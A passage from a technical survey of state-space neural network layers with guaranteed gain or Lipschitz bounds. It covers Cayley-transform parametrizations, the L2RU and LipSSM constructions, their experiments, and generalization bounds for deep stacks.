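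This is the energy argument of the bounded real lemma with $P = I$. Fixing $P = I$ loses no generality, because the change of coordinates $\tilde x = P^{1/2}x$ turns the stored energy $x^\top P x$ into $|\tilde x|^2$ and leaves the outputs unchanged. So every core that satisfies the lemma with $\gamma = 1$ has a block matrix of norm at most 1 in suitable coordinates. Yoshino and colleagues state the same equivalence for their layer condition, which also covers the activation function and lets the inputs and outputs carry different weights.

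### The Cayley transform

What remains is to generate matrices of norm at most 1 from unconstrained numbers. Take two square matrices $\Psi$ and $\Phi$ with arbitrary entries and compute

$$K = \Psi - \Psi^\top,\qquad Y = \Phi\Phi^\top,\qquad Z = K + Y,\qquad M = (I+Z)^{-1}(I-Z).$$

This is the generalized Cayley transform in the form Yoshino and colleagues use. $K$ is skew-symmetric ($K^\top = -K$), so $w^\top K w = 0$ for every vector $w$. $Y$ is positive semidefinite, so $w^\top Y w \ge 0$.

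The proof that the norm is at most 1 is short. The inverse exists, because $(I+Z)w = 0$ would imply $|w|^2 + w^\top Y w = 0$ and hence $w = 0$. Now take any vector $v$ and let $w = (I+Z)^{-1}v$. Then $v = w + Zw$, and since $I+Z$ and $I-Z$ commute, $Mv = w - Zw$. Expanding the two squared lengths gives

$$|v|^2 - |Mv|^2 = 4\,w^\top Z w = 4\,w^\top Y w \ge 0.$$

Solving for $Z$ gives $Z = (I-M)(I+M)^{-1}$, which works unless $M$ has the eigenvalue −1. No matrix of norm below 1 has that eigenvalue, so the transform can produce every such matrix. The construction is free, meaning it works for all parameter values, and in suitable coordinates it can produce every core whose gain is below the bound. If the core needs different numbers of inputs and outputs, one can build a larger square $M$ and delete the extra rows or columns, which cannot raise the norm. *LipKernel* instead uses a rectangular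 version of the transform, which produces two blocks $U$ and $V$ with $U^\top U + V^\top V = I$.

Setting $Y = 0$ turns the inequality into an equality, so $M$ preserves length and is orthogonal. *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (2021) cites an earlier finding that gradients can shrink during backpropagation when a layer's gain is only bounded above, and that orthogonal layers prevent this.

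Without $Y$, however, the Cayley map misses every orthogonal matrix with the eigenvalue −1, as the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes. *JPmHC Dynamical Isometry via Orthogonal Hyper-Connections* (2026) shows that the map reaches exactly the rotations without this eigenvalue. The missing rotations have measure zero among all rotations. But an orthogonal matrix with determinant −1 always has the eigenvalue −1, so the map also misses all of these matrices, which make up half of all orthogonal matrices. Including $Y$ fixes this in practice, because the map can then reach any missing matrix scaled by 0.999. L2RU uses the version without $Y$, so the gap affects it.

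### A core with eigenvalue 0.99 and gain 1

In two dimensions the skew-symmetric matrix contains a single number $k$, and the transform gives a rotation:

$$K = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & k\\ -k & 0\end{bmatrix}, \qquad M = \frac{1}{1+k^2}\begin{bmatrix} 1-k^2 & -2k\\ 2k & 1-k^2\end{bmatrix}.$$

For $k \approx 0.0709$ the cosine of the rotation angle is 0.99 and the sine is about 0.141. Reading off the four entries gives the core

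$$x(t+1) = 0.99\,x(t) - 0.141\,u(t),\qquad y(t) = 0.141\,x(t) + 0.99\,u(t).$$

Its eigenvalue is 0.99. With the input and output coefficients set to 1 and no direct term, this eigenvalue led to a gain of 100. Here the frequency response is

$$G(e^{i\omega}) = \frac{0.99\,e^{i\omega}-1}{e^{i\omega}-0.99},$$

and numerator and denominator have the same absolute value at every $\omega$. So the gain is exactly 1, and every input of finite energy comes out with exactly the energy it had going in. Engineers call this an all-pass filter. For a constant input, the path through the state alone settles at −1.99 times the input. The direct path contributes 0.99, which leaves −1. Training can move $k$ wherever it likes, and the eigenvalue will change, but the gain won't.

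The response to a single pulse of size 1 shows the drawback. The output is 0.99 immediately, then −0.0199, then −0.0197, and so on. About 98% of the pulse's energy leaves at once, and only 2% passes through the memory.

No other one-state core with this eigenvalue and gain at most 1 does better. In the coordinates where $M$ has norm at most 1, its first row and first column also have length at most 1, so $b^2 \le 1-\lambda^2$ and $c^2 \le 1-\lambda^2$. Hence

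$$|cb| \le 1-\lambda^2 = 0.0199,$$

and the product $cb$ is the same in all coordinates. For a general bound $\gamma$ the limit is $\gamma(1-\lambda^2)$. A single slowly fading mode can hold on to an input for a long time only if it records it faintly.

Several states combined can avoid this limit. If ten states form a chain and each passes its value to the next at every step, the chain outputs the input unchanged ten steps later. Its block matrix permutes the entries of a vector, so its gain is 1, even though every eigenvalue of its $A$ is 0. But this $A$ is not diagonalizable. Nearby matrices are, but in their diagonal form the chain becomes a sum of large terms that nearly cancel.

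### The square core of L2RU

Massai and colleagues have proposed two cores for L2RU. The original, from Massai and Ferrari-Trecate, requires the state, input and output to have the same dimension $n$, so we call it the square core. A linear encoder and decoder around the stack of layers convert between $n$ and the dimensions of the data.

The construction runs the bounded real lemma backwards. With its terms rearranged, the lemma demands that

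$$\begin{bmatrix} P - A^\top PA & -A^\top PB\\ -B^\top PA & \gamma^2 I - B^\top PB\end{bmatrix} = H, \qquad H = F + \begin{bmatrix} C^\top\\ D^\top\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} C & D\end{bmatrix},$$

for some positive definite $F$, which is the slack in the inequality. Ordinarily one knows the core and looks for $P$. Massai and Ferrari-Trecate choose $H$ and solve for $P$, $A$ and $B$:

1. Build $C$, $D$ and $F$ from free numbers, taking $F$ as a matrix times its own transpose plus a small multiple of the identity. Scale the parts that enter the lower right block $H_{22}$ so that its norm is $\gamma^2\sigma(\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is another free number and the sigmoid $\sigma$ keeps the factor below 1.
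2. Let $J = \gamma^2I - H_{22}$, which is now positive definite. The equation requires $B^\top PB = J$ and $A^\top PB = -H_{12}$. For a square, invertible $B$ these two together force $A^\top PA = H_{12}J^{-1}H_{12}^\top$, and the upper left block then gives $P = H_{11} + H_{12}J^{-1}H_{12}^\top$.
3. Split both matrices into triangular factors (the Cholesky decomposition), $P = L_PL_P^\top$ and $A^\top PA = L_NL_N^\top$. The solutions for $A$ are $A = L_P^{-\top}\,Q\,L_N^\top$ with $Q$ orthogonal. Compute $Q$ from a free matrix by the Cayley transform.
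4. Set $B = -A\,H_{12}^{-\top}J$.

The core has to be square because Step 2 needs an invertible $B$. Step 4 needs an invertible $H_{12}$, which is singular only on a set of measure zero. Near that set, $B$ remains bounded because $B^\top PB = J$, but computing it requires inverting an almost singular matrix, which amplifies rounding errors. The theorem does not account for these errors.

Massai and Ferrari-Trecate prove that this map is free, but their claim that it is also complete needs a correction. They restrict $Q$ to rotations and argue that a reflection could be moved into one of the triangular factors. This is algebraically valid, but standard Cholesky routines return the factor with a positive diagonal, so all three factors of $A$ have positive determinant, and so does $A$. For $n = 1$ the Cayley transform can only return $Q = 1$, so the formula cannot produce a core with $x(t+1)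 = -0.5\,x(t) + u(t)$, whatever the bound. In general it misses every $A$ with an odd number of negative real eigenvalues, and these matrices form a set of positive measure. Either of two simple changes makes the parametrization complete. One can choose before training whether to insert a reflection next to $Q$ (always including one would instead exclude the matrices with positive determinant), or enlarge the core by one dimension and let the extra state take a negative eigenvalue without contributing to the output.

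The more lasting drawback is the number of parameters and the amount of computation required. The square core trains $6n^2+2$ numbers to produce $4n^2$ matrix entries. Massai and Ferrari-Trecate point out that the spectral norm in step 1 takes work proportional to $n^3$, and suggest replacing it with an upper bound that is faster to compute when $n$ is large, though this loses completeness. The total work would still grow as $n^3$, because the triangular factors and the inverses also take cubic work.

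The square core's $A$ is dense, so one update of a 256-dimensional state takes 65,536 multiplications, compared with 256 for a diagonal $A$. A parallel scan would still give the right answer, but merging two steps would mean multiplying two dense matrices, which takes about 17 million multiplications. In practice, the square core therefore processes the sequence one step at a time and loses the main computational advantage of linear recurrence.

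Its starting point also takes some care, since the eigenvalues of $A$ emerge only at the end of the calculation. Massai and Ferrari-Trecate found a setting in which they are predictable. If the free matrices that build $C$, $D$ and the slack all start as the identity and the small extra multiple of the identity vanishes, then

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma(\alpha)}{3-\sigma(\alpha)}}\;Q.$$

All eigenvalues then have the same absolute value, which approaches 1 as $\sigma(\alpha)$ does, and $Q$ determines their angles. The experiments used $\sigma(\alpha) = 0.9837$, which puts the absolute value at about 0.988, so an input's effect on the state halves about every 56 steps. For this value, step 4 makes $C$ the identity and gives $B$ a norm of only about $0.014\gamma$. The core therefore starts with a long memory but adds little of each input to it, as the gain bound requires.

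### The diagonal core

Zakwan and colleagues describe a replacement that keeps the LRU's diagonal complex $A$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ that are always stable, and allows any numbers of states, inputs and outputs. To see how the gain bound enters, write the lemma in a larger but equivalent form (with $P$ rescaled):

$$\begin{bmatrix} P & PA & PB & 0\\ A^*P & P & 0 & C^*\\ B^*P & 0 & \gamma I & D^\top\\ 0 & C & D & \gamma I\end{bmatrix} \succ 0.$$

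The asterisk stands for the conjugate transpose. The upper left quarter contains only $P$ and $A$. Zakwan and colleagues take $P = A^*A + \epsilon I$ with a small positive $\epsilon$, which is diagonal, and for a diagonal $P$ this quarter is positive definite as soon as all $|\lambda_i| < 1$. The lower right quarter contains only $D$ and is positive definite when $\|D\| < \gamma$. They ensure this by setting

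$$D = \frac{\gamma}{\|\tilde D\|+\epsilon}\,\tilde D$$

for a free matrix $\tilde D$. $B$ and $C$ appear only in the blocks that couple the two quarters. If the free values for them are too large, a common factor shrinks both until the whole matrix is positive definite. A small enough factor always exists, so the parametrization is free.

Zakwan and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the parametrization leaves out some systems that meet the bound. The biggest loss comes from requiring $P$ to be diagonal. A diagonal $P$ gives each mode its own energy store, and the total doesn't account for modes cancelling each other in the output. The earlier example, the difference of two modes with eigenvalues 0.99 and 0.98 and unit input and output coefficients, has a true gain of 50. A general $P$ can prove any bound above 50, but the lowest bound a diagonal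 $P$ can prove is 100.5. If the user prescribes a bound of 60, the diagonal core can't represent this system, even though it meets the bound. The ten-step chain of states has the same problem because its diagonal approximations depend on cancellation.

Another handicap is that the direct term $D$ takes up almost all of the allowed gain over nearly all of the parameter space, although smaller values remain possible. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.001. If $\tilde D$ has norm 1, then $D$ has norm $0.999\gamma$, and training must shrink $\tilde D$ to a norm of 0.001 to bring $D$ down to half the bound. For a core with one input and one output, the row-and-column argument used for the rotation shows that if the direct term is $d\gamma$, then $|CB| \le \gamma(1-d^2)$. For $d = 0.999$, the first value to emerge from memory is therefore at most 0.2% of $\gamma$ times the input. With many channels, this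 limit affects only the directions that $D$ amplifies most. Zakwan and colleagues count it as an advantage that the core's gain can come very close to $\gamma$, especially when $\epsilon$ is small, but a core can also reach that gain by mostly copying its input, without remembering anything.

In exchange, the parallel scan works again, and a long memory is simple to set up. The eigenvalues are directly trainable, so they can start at any absolute value below 1 with any spread of angles, as in the LRU. This removes the constraint in the square core's recipe that all modes share one absolute value.

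### What the experiments measure

Massai and Ferrari-Trecate originally tested L2RU on a simulation of three connected water tanks, with a pump that returns water from the last tank to the first. They drove the system with random inflows, added noise to the measured levels, and recorded sequences of 2,000 points, using 70% for training. They modelled each tank with a two-layer L2RU using the square core, and chose bounds that guaranteed the connected model would be stable. Over ten runs, their long-memory initialization clearly beat a random one.

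The L2RU paper also compares its model with an ordinary recurrent network and with recurrent equilibrium networks (RENs), which are nonlinear recurrent models with built-in guarantees. L2RU was more accurate than the ordinary network and about as accurate as the REN, so the paper's claim of "superior performance" holds only against the ordinary network. L2RU did train faster than the REN, taking 12 minutes rather than about 30, with 7,000 parameters each and 1,500 passes through the data. That speedup is modest for a linear recurrence, probably because L2RU's $A$ matrix is dense.

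A prescribed bound can also reduce accuracy, depending on the gain of the system to be learned. If the target is linear with gain 3, no training method can match it under a bound $\gamma$ below 3. At the frequency where the target amplifies most, the core's response must differ from the target's by at least $3-\gamma$, so with a bound of 1 it misses at least two thirds of the output there. With a bound above 3, the target is admissible, and any remaining error in a complete core comes from the optimizer. The diagonal core may need a bound well above 3, depending on how much the target relies on cancellation. In the extended version of their work, Massai and colleagues contrast L2RU with an unconstrained linear model, whose worst-case amplification depends on how training goes. L2RU's gain stays within the prescribed bound whatever the data.

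The diagonal core's advantage should grow with sequence length, because only its recurrence can be scanned efficiently in parallel. In practice, how large the advantage is also depends on the size of the model and on the rest of the training step.

The most direct comparison uses Cascaded Tanks, a standard benchmark in which a model predicts the water level in the lower of two tanks from a pump's voltage. Massai and colleagues put each core into the same surrounding architecture and report its results with the initialization that did best on a monitoring set. The figures are means and standard deviations over four runs, and RMSE is the root-mean-square error.

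| Core | Parameters | Test RMSE | Training time | Learned bound $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1,358 | 0.316 ± 0.054 | 83.2 ± 1.1 s | 1.30 ± 0.11 |
| Diagonal | 1,385 | 0.430 ± 0.140 | 12.9 ± 0.4 s | 1.90 ± 0.33 |

The diagonal core trained about six and a half times faster than the square core, and its error was about a third higher. The difference in speed is clear, but the difference in accuracy is only roughly one and a half standard errors, with four runs per core. The models are also tiny, and the comparison matches their parameter counts rather than their training time. In the 83 seconds the square core took to train, one could train six diagonal models and keep the best.

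The last column matters more for guarantees. $\gamma$ was trained in this test, so the bound was not fixed in advance. This is legitimate because the formula holds for any positive $\gamma$ and the final value is known. The diagonal core ended with a bound nearly 50% larger than the square core's and was still less accurate on average, as one would expect if it needs a larger bound to compensate for the systems it excludes. The gap in accuracy might well have been wider if both cores had been held to a bound of 1.3, but the table does not measure accuracy under a fixed bound.

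### The GLU blocks

The theorem that extends the bound from the cores to a whole L2RU assumes that each nonlinear function between the cores has a known Lipschitz bound $\zeta$ and maps zero to zero. The LRU's gated linear unit (GLU) has no Lipschitz bound because its slope has no upper limit. In the simplest case, $u_1\,\sigma(u_2)$ with $u_1 = 1000$, raising $u_2$ from 0 to 0.01 raises the output from 500 to 502.5, 250 times the change in the input.

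The group's software package, *neural ssm* on PyPI, offers both GLU and LGLU, and ties the prescribed bound to "a Lipschitz-bounded nonlinearity such as LGLU". The theorem applies to models that use LGLU. The ordinary GLU doesn't meet the theorem's Lipschitz assumption, but the proof uses that assumption only to infer that $\|\mu(u)\| \le \zeta\|u\|$ for each nonlinear function $\mu$. Because the sigmoid never exceeds 1, GLU also satisfies this inequality, with $\zeta$ as the norm of the matrix that produces the gated values, provided that path has no constant offset. A program that controls this norm can therefore still guarantee a bound on the L2 gain of the whole model, but it can't guarantee a Lipschitz bound, so there is no certified radius for small changes to a large input.

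## What bound holds for a deep stack of layers?

A deep SSM alternates linear cores with nonlinear functions, so bounding the gain of each core is only a start. In L2RU, Massai and colleagues give every layer the form

$$y = u + \mu(g(u)),$$

where $g$ is a linear core with gain at most $\gamma$, $\mu$ is a nonlinear function with Lipschitz bound $\zeta$, and the first term is the skip connection. Let two input sequences differ by $\Delta u$. The outputs of the core then differ by at most $\gamma\|\Delta u\|$, and $\mu$ stretches this difference by at most $\zeta$. The skip connection contributes $\Delta u$ itself. By the triangle inequality,

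$$\|\Delta y\| \le (1+\gamma\zeta)\,\|\Delta u\|.$$

The output of each layer is the input of the next, so the factors multiply. A stack of $r$ layers has Lipschitz bound

$$L = \prod_{i=1}^{r} (1+\gamma_i\zeta_i).$$

For six layers, this gives $2^6 = 64$ when $\gamma\zeta = 1$ and about 1.8 when $\gamma\zeta = 0.1$. The bound need not grow without limit as layers are added. If every layer has $\gamma\zeta = 1/r$, the product stays below $e \approx 2.72$ however large $r$ is, but each layer of a deep stack can then make only a small correction to its input.

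L2RU does not fix the individual factors in advance. The $\gamma_i$ and $\zeta_i$ are trainable, and the decoder, the linear map at the end of the model, absorbs whatever they multiply to. If $\hat\gamma$ is the prescribed total, $E$ the encoder and $\tilde H$ a free matrix, the decoder is

$$H = \frac{\hat\gamma}{\|\tilde H\|\,\|E\|}\;\prod_{i=1}^{r}\frac{1}{1+\gamma_i\zeta_i}\;\tilde H.$$

The norm of $H$ times the product bound times the norm of $E$ then equals $\hat\gamma$. With six layers at $\gamma\zeta=1$, an encoder of norm 1 and a prescribed total of $\hat\gamma=1$, the decoder has norm 1/64.

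Dividing by 64 shrinks the margins between the class scores by the same factor as the Lipschitz bound, so it does not by itself change the certified radius or make a classifier more robust. Slack, the factor by which the product exceeds the true Lipschitz constant, does reduce the radius.

### When the product is exact and when it is loose

The product of the layer bounds can be exact. Suppose every core is $x(t+1) = 0.99\,x(t) + 0.01\,u(t)$ with $y(t)=x(t)$, which has gain 1, and $\mu$ is tanh. If the input is a tiny constant held for a long time, the core and tanh each return it almost unchanged. The skip connection adds the input back, so the layer nearly doubles it. Six such layers multiply the input by a factor that can be made arbitrarily close to 64, so no smaller bound is valid.

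If the core instead only flips the sign of its input, its gain is still 1, so the product is still 64. But the layer then computes $y = u - \tanh(u)$, the earlier example of a skip connection that never enlarges a difference, so the product is 64 times too large. If an L2RU contained this stack and had a prescribed total of 1, its true Lipschitz constant would be at most 1/64.

The bound is also loose when a core's true gain is below its prescribed bound. Massai and colleagues trained a single diagonal core to imitate a linear system with gain 3, and repeated this with prescribed bounds from 1 to 12. Even with the larger bounds, the learned core's gain stayed well below 3. Suppose six layers each had such a core, with a prescribed bound of 12 and $\zeta = 1$. The decoder would divide by $13^6$, about 4.8 million, although the product computed from the true gains would be below $4^6 = 4096$.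 In a full L2RU, training can lower the $\gamma_i$, which may prevent much of this. Computing each core's exact gain after training and using it in the product also gives a smaller valid bound for the same model, but doesn't improve the model's fit to its data.

### Passing a weighting from layer to layer

Multiplying the exact Lipschitz constants of the layers can still give a loose bound for the whole stack, because different layers may amplify different directions in the input. Suppose the first layer doubles channel 1 and halves channel 2, and the second layer does the reverse. Each layer has Lipschitz constant 2, so the product is 4, but together they return the input unchanged, so the stack's actual constant is 1.

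The remedy is to measure the signal between the layers with a weighted norm. For a positive definite matrix $Q$, let $\|u\|_Q^2 = \sum_t u(t)^\top Q\,u(t)$. In the example, with $Q = \mathrm{diag}(1/4,\,4)$, the $Q$-norm of the first layer's output equals the ordinary norm of its input, and the ordinary norm of the second layer's output equals the $Q$-norm of its input. Combining the two equalities gives the correct constant of 1.

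In general, choose a matrix $Q_l$ for the signal after layer $l$, and require every layer to satisfy

$$\|\Delta y_l\|_{Q_l}^2 \le \|\Delta y_{l-1}\|_{Q_{l-1}}^2,$$

where $y_0$ is the input of the network. Adding up these inequalities cancels everything in between and leaves $\|\Delta y_L\|_{Q_L} \le \|\Delta y_0\|_{Q_0}$ for a network of $L$ layers. Setting $Q_0 = \rho^2 I$ and $Q_L = I$ turns this into an ordinary Lipschitz bound $\rho$. The matrices in the middle are free, provided that each pair of neighbouring layers uses the same one. *LipKernel* proves the result in this form and points out that any kind of layer may join the chain if it satisfies such an inequality.

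*LipKernel* also contains an example with an activation function. A network with two hidden neurons computes

$$f(u) = \tanh(u+1) - \tanh(u-1) - 0.5,$$

which is close to $\cos(u)$ between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$. Both of its weight matrices have norm $\sqrt2$, so the product bound is 2. But the slope of $f$ is the difference of two numbers between 0 and 1, so it can never exceed 1 in absolute value, and the joint certificate proves exactly this bound of 1. The usual way to enforce a product bound of 1 would divide both weight matrices by $\sqrt2$. The slope of the network could then never exceed 1/2, while the cosine reaches a slope of 1 at the ends of the interval.

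### LipSSM

LipSSM, which Yoshino and colleagues proposed in September 2026, applies this chain to state-space layers. Each layer consists of a linear core followed by an activation whose slope lies between 0 and 1, such as ReLU or tanh. The condition on layer $l$ is

$$\begin{bmatrix} P - A^\top PA & -A^\top PB & -C^\top S\\ -B^\top PA & Q_{l-1} - B^\top PB & -D^\top S\\ -SC & -SD & 2S - Q_l\end{bmatrix} \succeq 0.$$

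This is the earlier inequality for a core with an activation, except that $Q_{l-1}$ replaces $\gamma^2 I$ and $Q_l$ replaces $I$. As before, $P$ measures the energy stored in the state, and the positive diagonal matrix $S$ weights the neurons' slope constraints.

To satisfy the condition for all values of the trainable parameters, LipSSM builds the layers in order:

1. The generalized Cayley transform produces a matrix of norm at most 1, which splits into four blocks $\tilde A$, $\tilde B$, $\tilde C$ and $\tilde D$.
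2. A second Cayley transform produces another matrix $R$ of norm at most 1, and a trainable vector produces the positive diagonal matrix $S$. The outgoing weighting is $Q_l = S^{1/2}R^\top R\,S^{1/2}$.
3. The activation adds its own weighting, $W = S(2S-Q_l)^{-1}S$.
4. With $P = I$, the matrices of the layer are
$$A = \tilde A,\qquad B = \tilde B\,Q_{l-1}^{1/2},\qquad C = W^{-1/2}\tilde C,\qquad D = W^{-1/2}\tilde D\,Q_{l-1}^{1/2}.$$
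5. The layer passes $Q_l$ to the next one. In the last layer, $Q_L$ is fixed in advance, and only $S$ is adjusted to fit it.

If $Q_{l-1}$ is large in some direction, the previous layer passes only small changes in that direction. The factor $Q_{l-1}^{1/2}$ in $B$ and $D$ then allows the current layer to amplify those changes more.

Yoshino and colleagues also train a general $P$, but $P$ only changes the coordinates of the state, so the gradients of its parameters are always zero.

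Step 2 is more restrictive than necessary. The layer condition allows $Q_l$ to be as large as $2S$, but since $R$ has norm at most 1, $Q_l$ cannot exceed $S$. This makes no difference when $Q_l$ is diagonal, because $S = Q_l$ is then the best choice, but in the cosine example $Q_1$ has to couple the two neurons. With that network's weights, the best bound that LipSSM's construction can prove is $\sqrt2$, which improves on the product bound of 2 but is looser than the bound of 1 that *LipKernel* proves. Multiplying $R$ by a number just below $\sqrt2$ would close almost all of that gap.

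*LipKernel* uses the full range up to $2S$, but it applies to convolutional networks. A convolution along a sequence computes each output from a fixed number of recent inputs, so it is a linear core whose state stores those inputs. $A$ shifts the stored values along by one place, $B$ inserts the newest, and $C$ and $D$ contain the weights of the convolution kernel. Training therefore changes only $C$ and $D$. After training, the layer runs as an ordinary convolution without overhead. *LipKernel* also covers images, where the recurrence runs in two directions, and pooling layers, which summarize neighbouring values. It cannot retain an input for longer than the kernels reach. LipSSM removes this limit by learning $A$ and $B$ as well.

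### What the two tests of LipSSM show

Yoshino and colleagues first checked the bound numerically. They set it to 1 and searched for the largest norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of all outputs with respect to all inputs. They tested networks of 1, 2, 4 and 8 layers with 4 to 32 states per layer, on sequences of 32 steps, and ran the search 100 times for each combination. The largest norm found in each run was between 0.996 and 1.

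This agrees with the theorem, and Yoshino and colleagues conclude that the bound is tight. However, the search adjusted the network's weights together with its input, so it shows only that some LipSSM networks come close to the bound, not how close a network trained on data would come. A design that uses only the product bound could pass the same test, for example with layers that leave small signals unchanged.

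In the second test, LipSSM and LipKernel networks learned to imitate the system

$$x(t) = \alpha\,x(t-1) + u(t),\qquad y(t) = \tanh(x(t))$$

from 5,000 random sequences of 100 steps. Every network had two layers and a prescribed bound of 10. LipSSM had two states per layer, and LipKernel had kernels of 3, 7 or 11 steps, of which 7 always did best. The error in the table is the normalized mean squared error, and the sensitivity is the largest Jacobian norm measured after training.

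| Memory parameter $\alpha$ | Lipschitz constant of the target | Best LipKernel: error | LipSSM: error | Best LipKernel: sensitivity | LipSSM: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1293 | 0.0005 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.1754 | 0.0006 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.4304 | 0.0031 | 1.7 | 6.0 |

LipSSM was far more accurate, but slower. At $\alpha = 0.9$, it took 5.0 milliseconds to run, compared with 0.43 for the best LipKernel. Training took about 100 minutes, compared with 10. Diagonalizing $A$ after training and using a parallel scan would probably reduce the running time.

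LipKernel's finite memory does not seem to explain the gap in accuracy. In the first row, where $\alpha = 0.1$, the influence of an input fades so quickly that three steps capture all but about a millionth of the energy of the target's response to a pulse, yet the LipKernel with three-step kernels had an error of 0.27. Increasing the kernel length from 7 to 11 steps also made the error worse for every $\alpha$. The most likely cause is the optimization of the LipKernel networks, so the test may overstate LipSSM's advantage.

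The test also can't show whether joint certification helps. The model has 50 parameters, which matches LipSSM's formulas for two layers with two states and a single channel each. With a single channel, every $Q_l$ is a scalar. Each layer has Lipschitz bound $\sqrt{Q_{l-1}/Q_l}$, and multiplying these gives the product bound again. Training determines how the total of 10 is divided between the layers, but L2RU's trainable $\gamma_i$ do this too. Joint certification can improve on the product bound only when there are several channels.

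Yoshino and colleagues did not compare LipSSM with L2RU or with an unconstrained SSM, so how much the guarantee reduces performance is unknown, even on this small task. The target also has nearly the same structure as a LipSSM layer. LipSSM has no skip connections, which most deep SSMs use.

The underlying theory also allows skip connections. If $\Delta w$ is the change in the activation's output, the change in the layer's output becomes $\Delta u + \Delta w$, and the condition remains linear in $P$, $S$ and the weightings. A standard solver could therefore certify the layers of a trained network with skip connections jointly, and for the stack of $u - \tanh(u)$ layers this would prove the correct bound of 1. However, LipSSM lacks a formula that generates layers with skip connections from unconstrained numbers.

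### Parts that break the chain

Any component without a Lipschitz bound, such as the gated linear unit, makes the product of the layers' bounds infinite. L2RU instead uses activation functions or small neural networks with a prescribed bound. Clipping can also make a gate's bound finite. If a gate multiplies a value clipped to the range from −4 to 4 by the sigmoid of a second value, its Lipschitz constant is at most $\sqrt2$.

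Layer normalization subtracts the mean over the channels at each step and divides by their standard deviation, which is close to zero when the channels are nearly equal. Implementations add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the variance to prevent division by zero, and this gives the operation a Lipschitz constant of $1/\sqrt\epsilon$, or about 316 for a typical $\epsilon$ of $10^{-5}$. Six such operations contribute a factor of $10^{15}$ to the product, which makes the bound useless for certification.

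Subtracting the mean never enlarges the difference between two inputs, so a certified model can keep that step and replace the division with a fixed scaling. Batch normalization already works this way after training, when it multiplies each channel by a constant that one can merge into the neighbouring linear map and include in that map's norm. Neither L2RU nor LipSSM has a normalization layer.

Another way to handle a gate is to limit the size of the inputs. If every layer also has a known bound, we can compute a maximum size for the signals inside the network. The slope of the gate is limited within that range. The resulting constant can be very large, because the range may grow from layer to layer.

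### A bound on the error for new data

This assumption of limited inputs appears in a theorem that instead bounds how much worse a trained model may do on new data than on its training data. In *Length independent generalization bounds for deep SSM architectures*, Rácz, Petreczky and Daróczy (2024) describe it as the first such bound for deep SSMs. It covers stacks of stable cores with ordinary neural networks or gated linear units between them.

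The proof uses a measure of how well a class of models can fit noise. Each training sequence gets a random sign, plus or minus, and the measure is how strongly the outputs of the best-chosen model can correlate with these signs. A class that fits random signs well may also have fitted accidental patterns in its training data. Rácz and colleagues show that each layer multiplies this quantity by at most some factor and adds at most a constant divided by $\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of training sequences. As with Lipschitz bounds, the factors of successive layers multiply.

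With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average loss on new data then exceeds the average loss on the training data by at most

$$\frac{\ell\,(aU + c)}{\sqrt N} + b\,\sqrt{\frac{2\log(4/\delta)}{N}}, \qquad a \le k_E\,k_H \prod_{i=1}^{r}(m_i K + \alpha_i).$$

Here the loss function has Lipschitz constant $\ell$ and largest value $b$, and $U$ bounds the energy norm of the input sequences. The constants $k_E$ and $k_H$ bound the norms of the encoder and decoder, and $c$ collects the additive constants from the layers. In the product, $m_i$ is the factor for the nonlinear function of layer $i$, $K$ bounds the size of all the cores, and $\alpha_i$ is the strength of the skip connection. With $\alpha_i = 1$, the product has the same form as L2RU's.

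Rácz and colleagues assume that the training sequences are independent samples from the same source as the new data, and that the model averages over time and returns a single number. They also require all weights to stay below fixed limits. The bound holds for every model within these limits at once, regardless of how the model was trained.

The dependence on stability enters through $K$, which replaces the L2 gain with two other measures of a core. One is the sum of the absolute values of its response to a single pulse (the $\ell_1$ norm), and the other is the square root of the sum of their squares (the $H_2$ norm). For a core with one input and one output and $\|A\| \le \beta < 1$, they satisfy

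$$\|g\|_{\ell_1} \le |D| + \frac{\|B\|\|C\|}{1-\beta}, \qquad \|g\|_{H_2} \le \sqrt{|D|^2 + \frac{\|B\|^2\|C\|^2}{1-\beta^2}}.$$

(Rácz and colleagues state the first inequality for any number of inputs, but with $n$ inputs the right-hand side needs an extra factor of $\sqrt n$.)

With $B$ and $C$ fixed, a more stable core has a smaller norm, which improves the bound. Rácz and colleagues give this as a theoretical reason for using stable layers. The effect grows quickly with depth. For a one-state core with input and output coefficients of 1 and no direct term, moving the eigenvalue from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the $\ell_1$ norm from 100 to 1,000. Making this change in every layer of a six-layer stack with $m_i = \alpha_i = 1$ increases the product almost a millionfold.

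Long memory need not generalize badly. If the input coefficient is $1-\lambda$, the $\ell_1$ norm is 1 for every eigenvalue $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, so the size of the input coefficient matters as much as the eigenvalue. But the LRU's stability formula does not satisfy the theorem on its own, because it allows eigenvalues arbitrarily close to 1, so no single $K$ covers all the models that training could reach. A limit on the L2 gain comes closer, but the L2 gain differs from the $\ell_1$ norm. The all-pass filter built earlier from a rotation has eigenvalue 0.99 and L2 gain 1, but its $\ell_1$ norm is about 3, because the direct term contributes 0.99 and the memory 1.99.

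The formula does not contain the sequence length $T$, whereas Rácz and colleagues note that the corresponding bounds for multi-layer transformers grow with the logarithm of the length. However, the bound can still grow with length through $U$, which limits the energy of the whole sequence. If the inputs have size about 1 at every step, as they do after the usual standardization, their energy norm is $\sqrt T$, so $U$ is 128 for sequences of 16,384 steps. With six layers at $m_iK = \alpha_i = 1$ and all the other factors equal to 1, the first term is at least $64 \times 128/\sqrt N$. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound is uninformative unless this term is below 1, which requires more than 67 million training sequences.

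The published version of the theorem (2025) applies explicitly to non-selective architectures, whose matrices do not depend on the input. For Mamba's selective layers, *Generalization Error Analysis for Selective State-Space Models Through the Lens of Attention* derives a length-independent bound using their similarity to attention.

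## What can be guaranteed in a feedback loop?

In the stacks described so far, signals only move forward from one layer to the next. In a feedback loop, a system's output returns to its input. A controller that steers a robot and reads its sensors forms a loop with the robot, and some recurrent networks contain an internal loop that feeds activations back into the state. Multiplying the gains along the path no longer gives a bound, because a signal can go round the loop any number of times and grow on every pass. But by the small-gain theorem, the total stays finite if the product of the gains is below 1, because each pass then shrinks the signal.

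### The small-gain theorem

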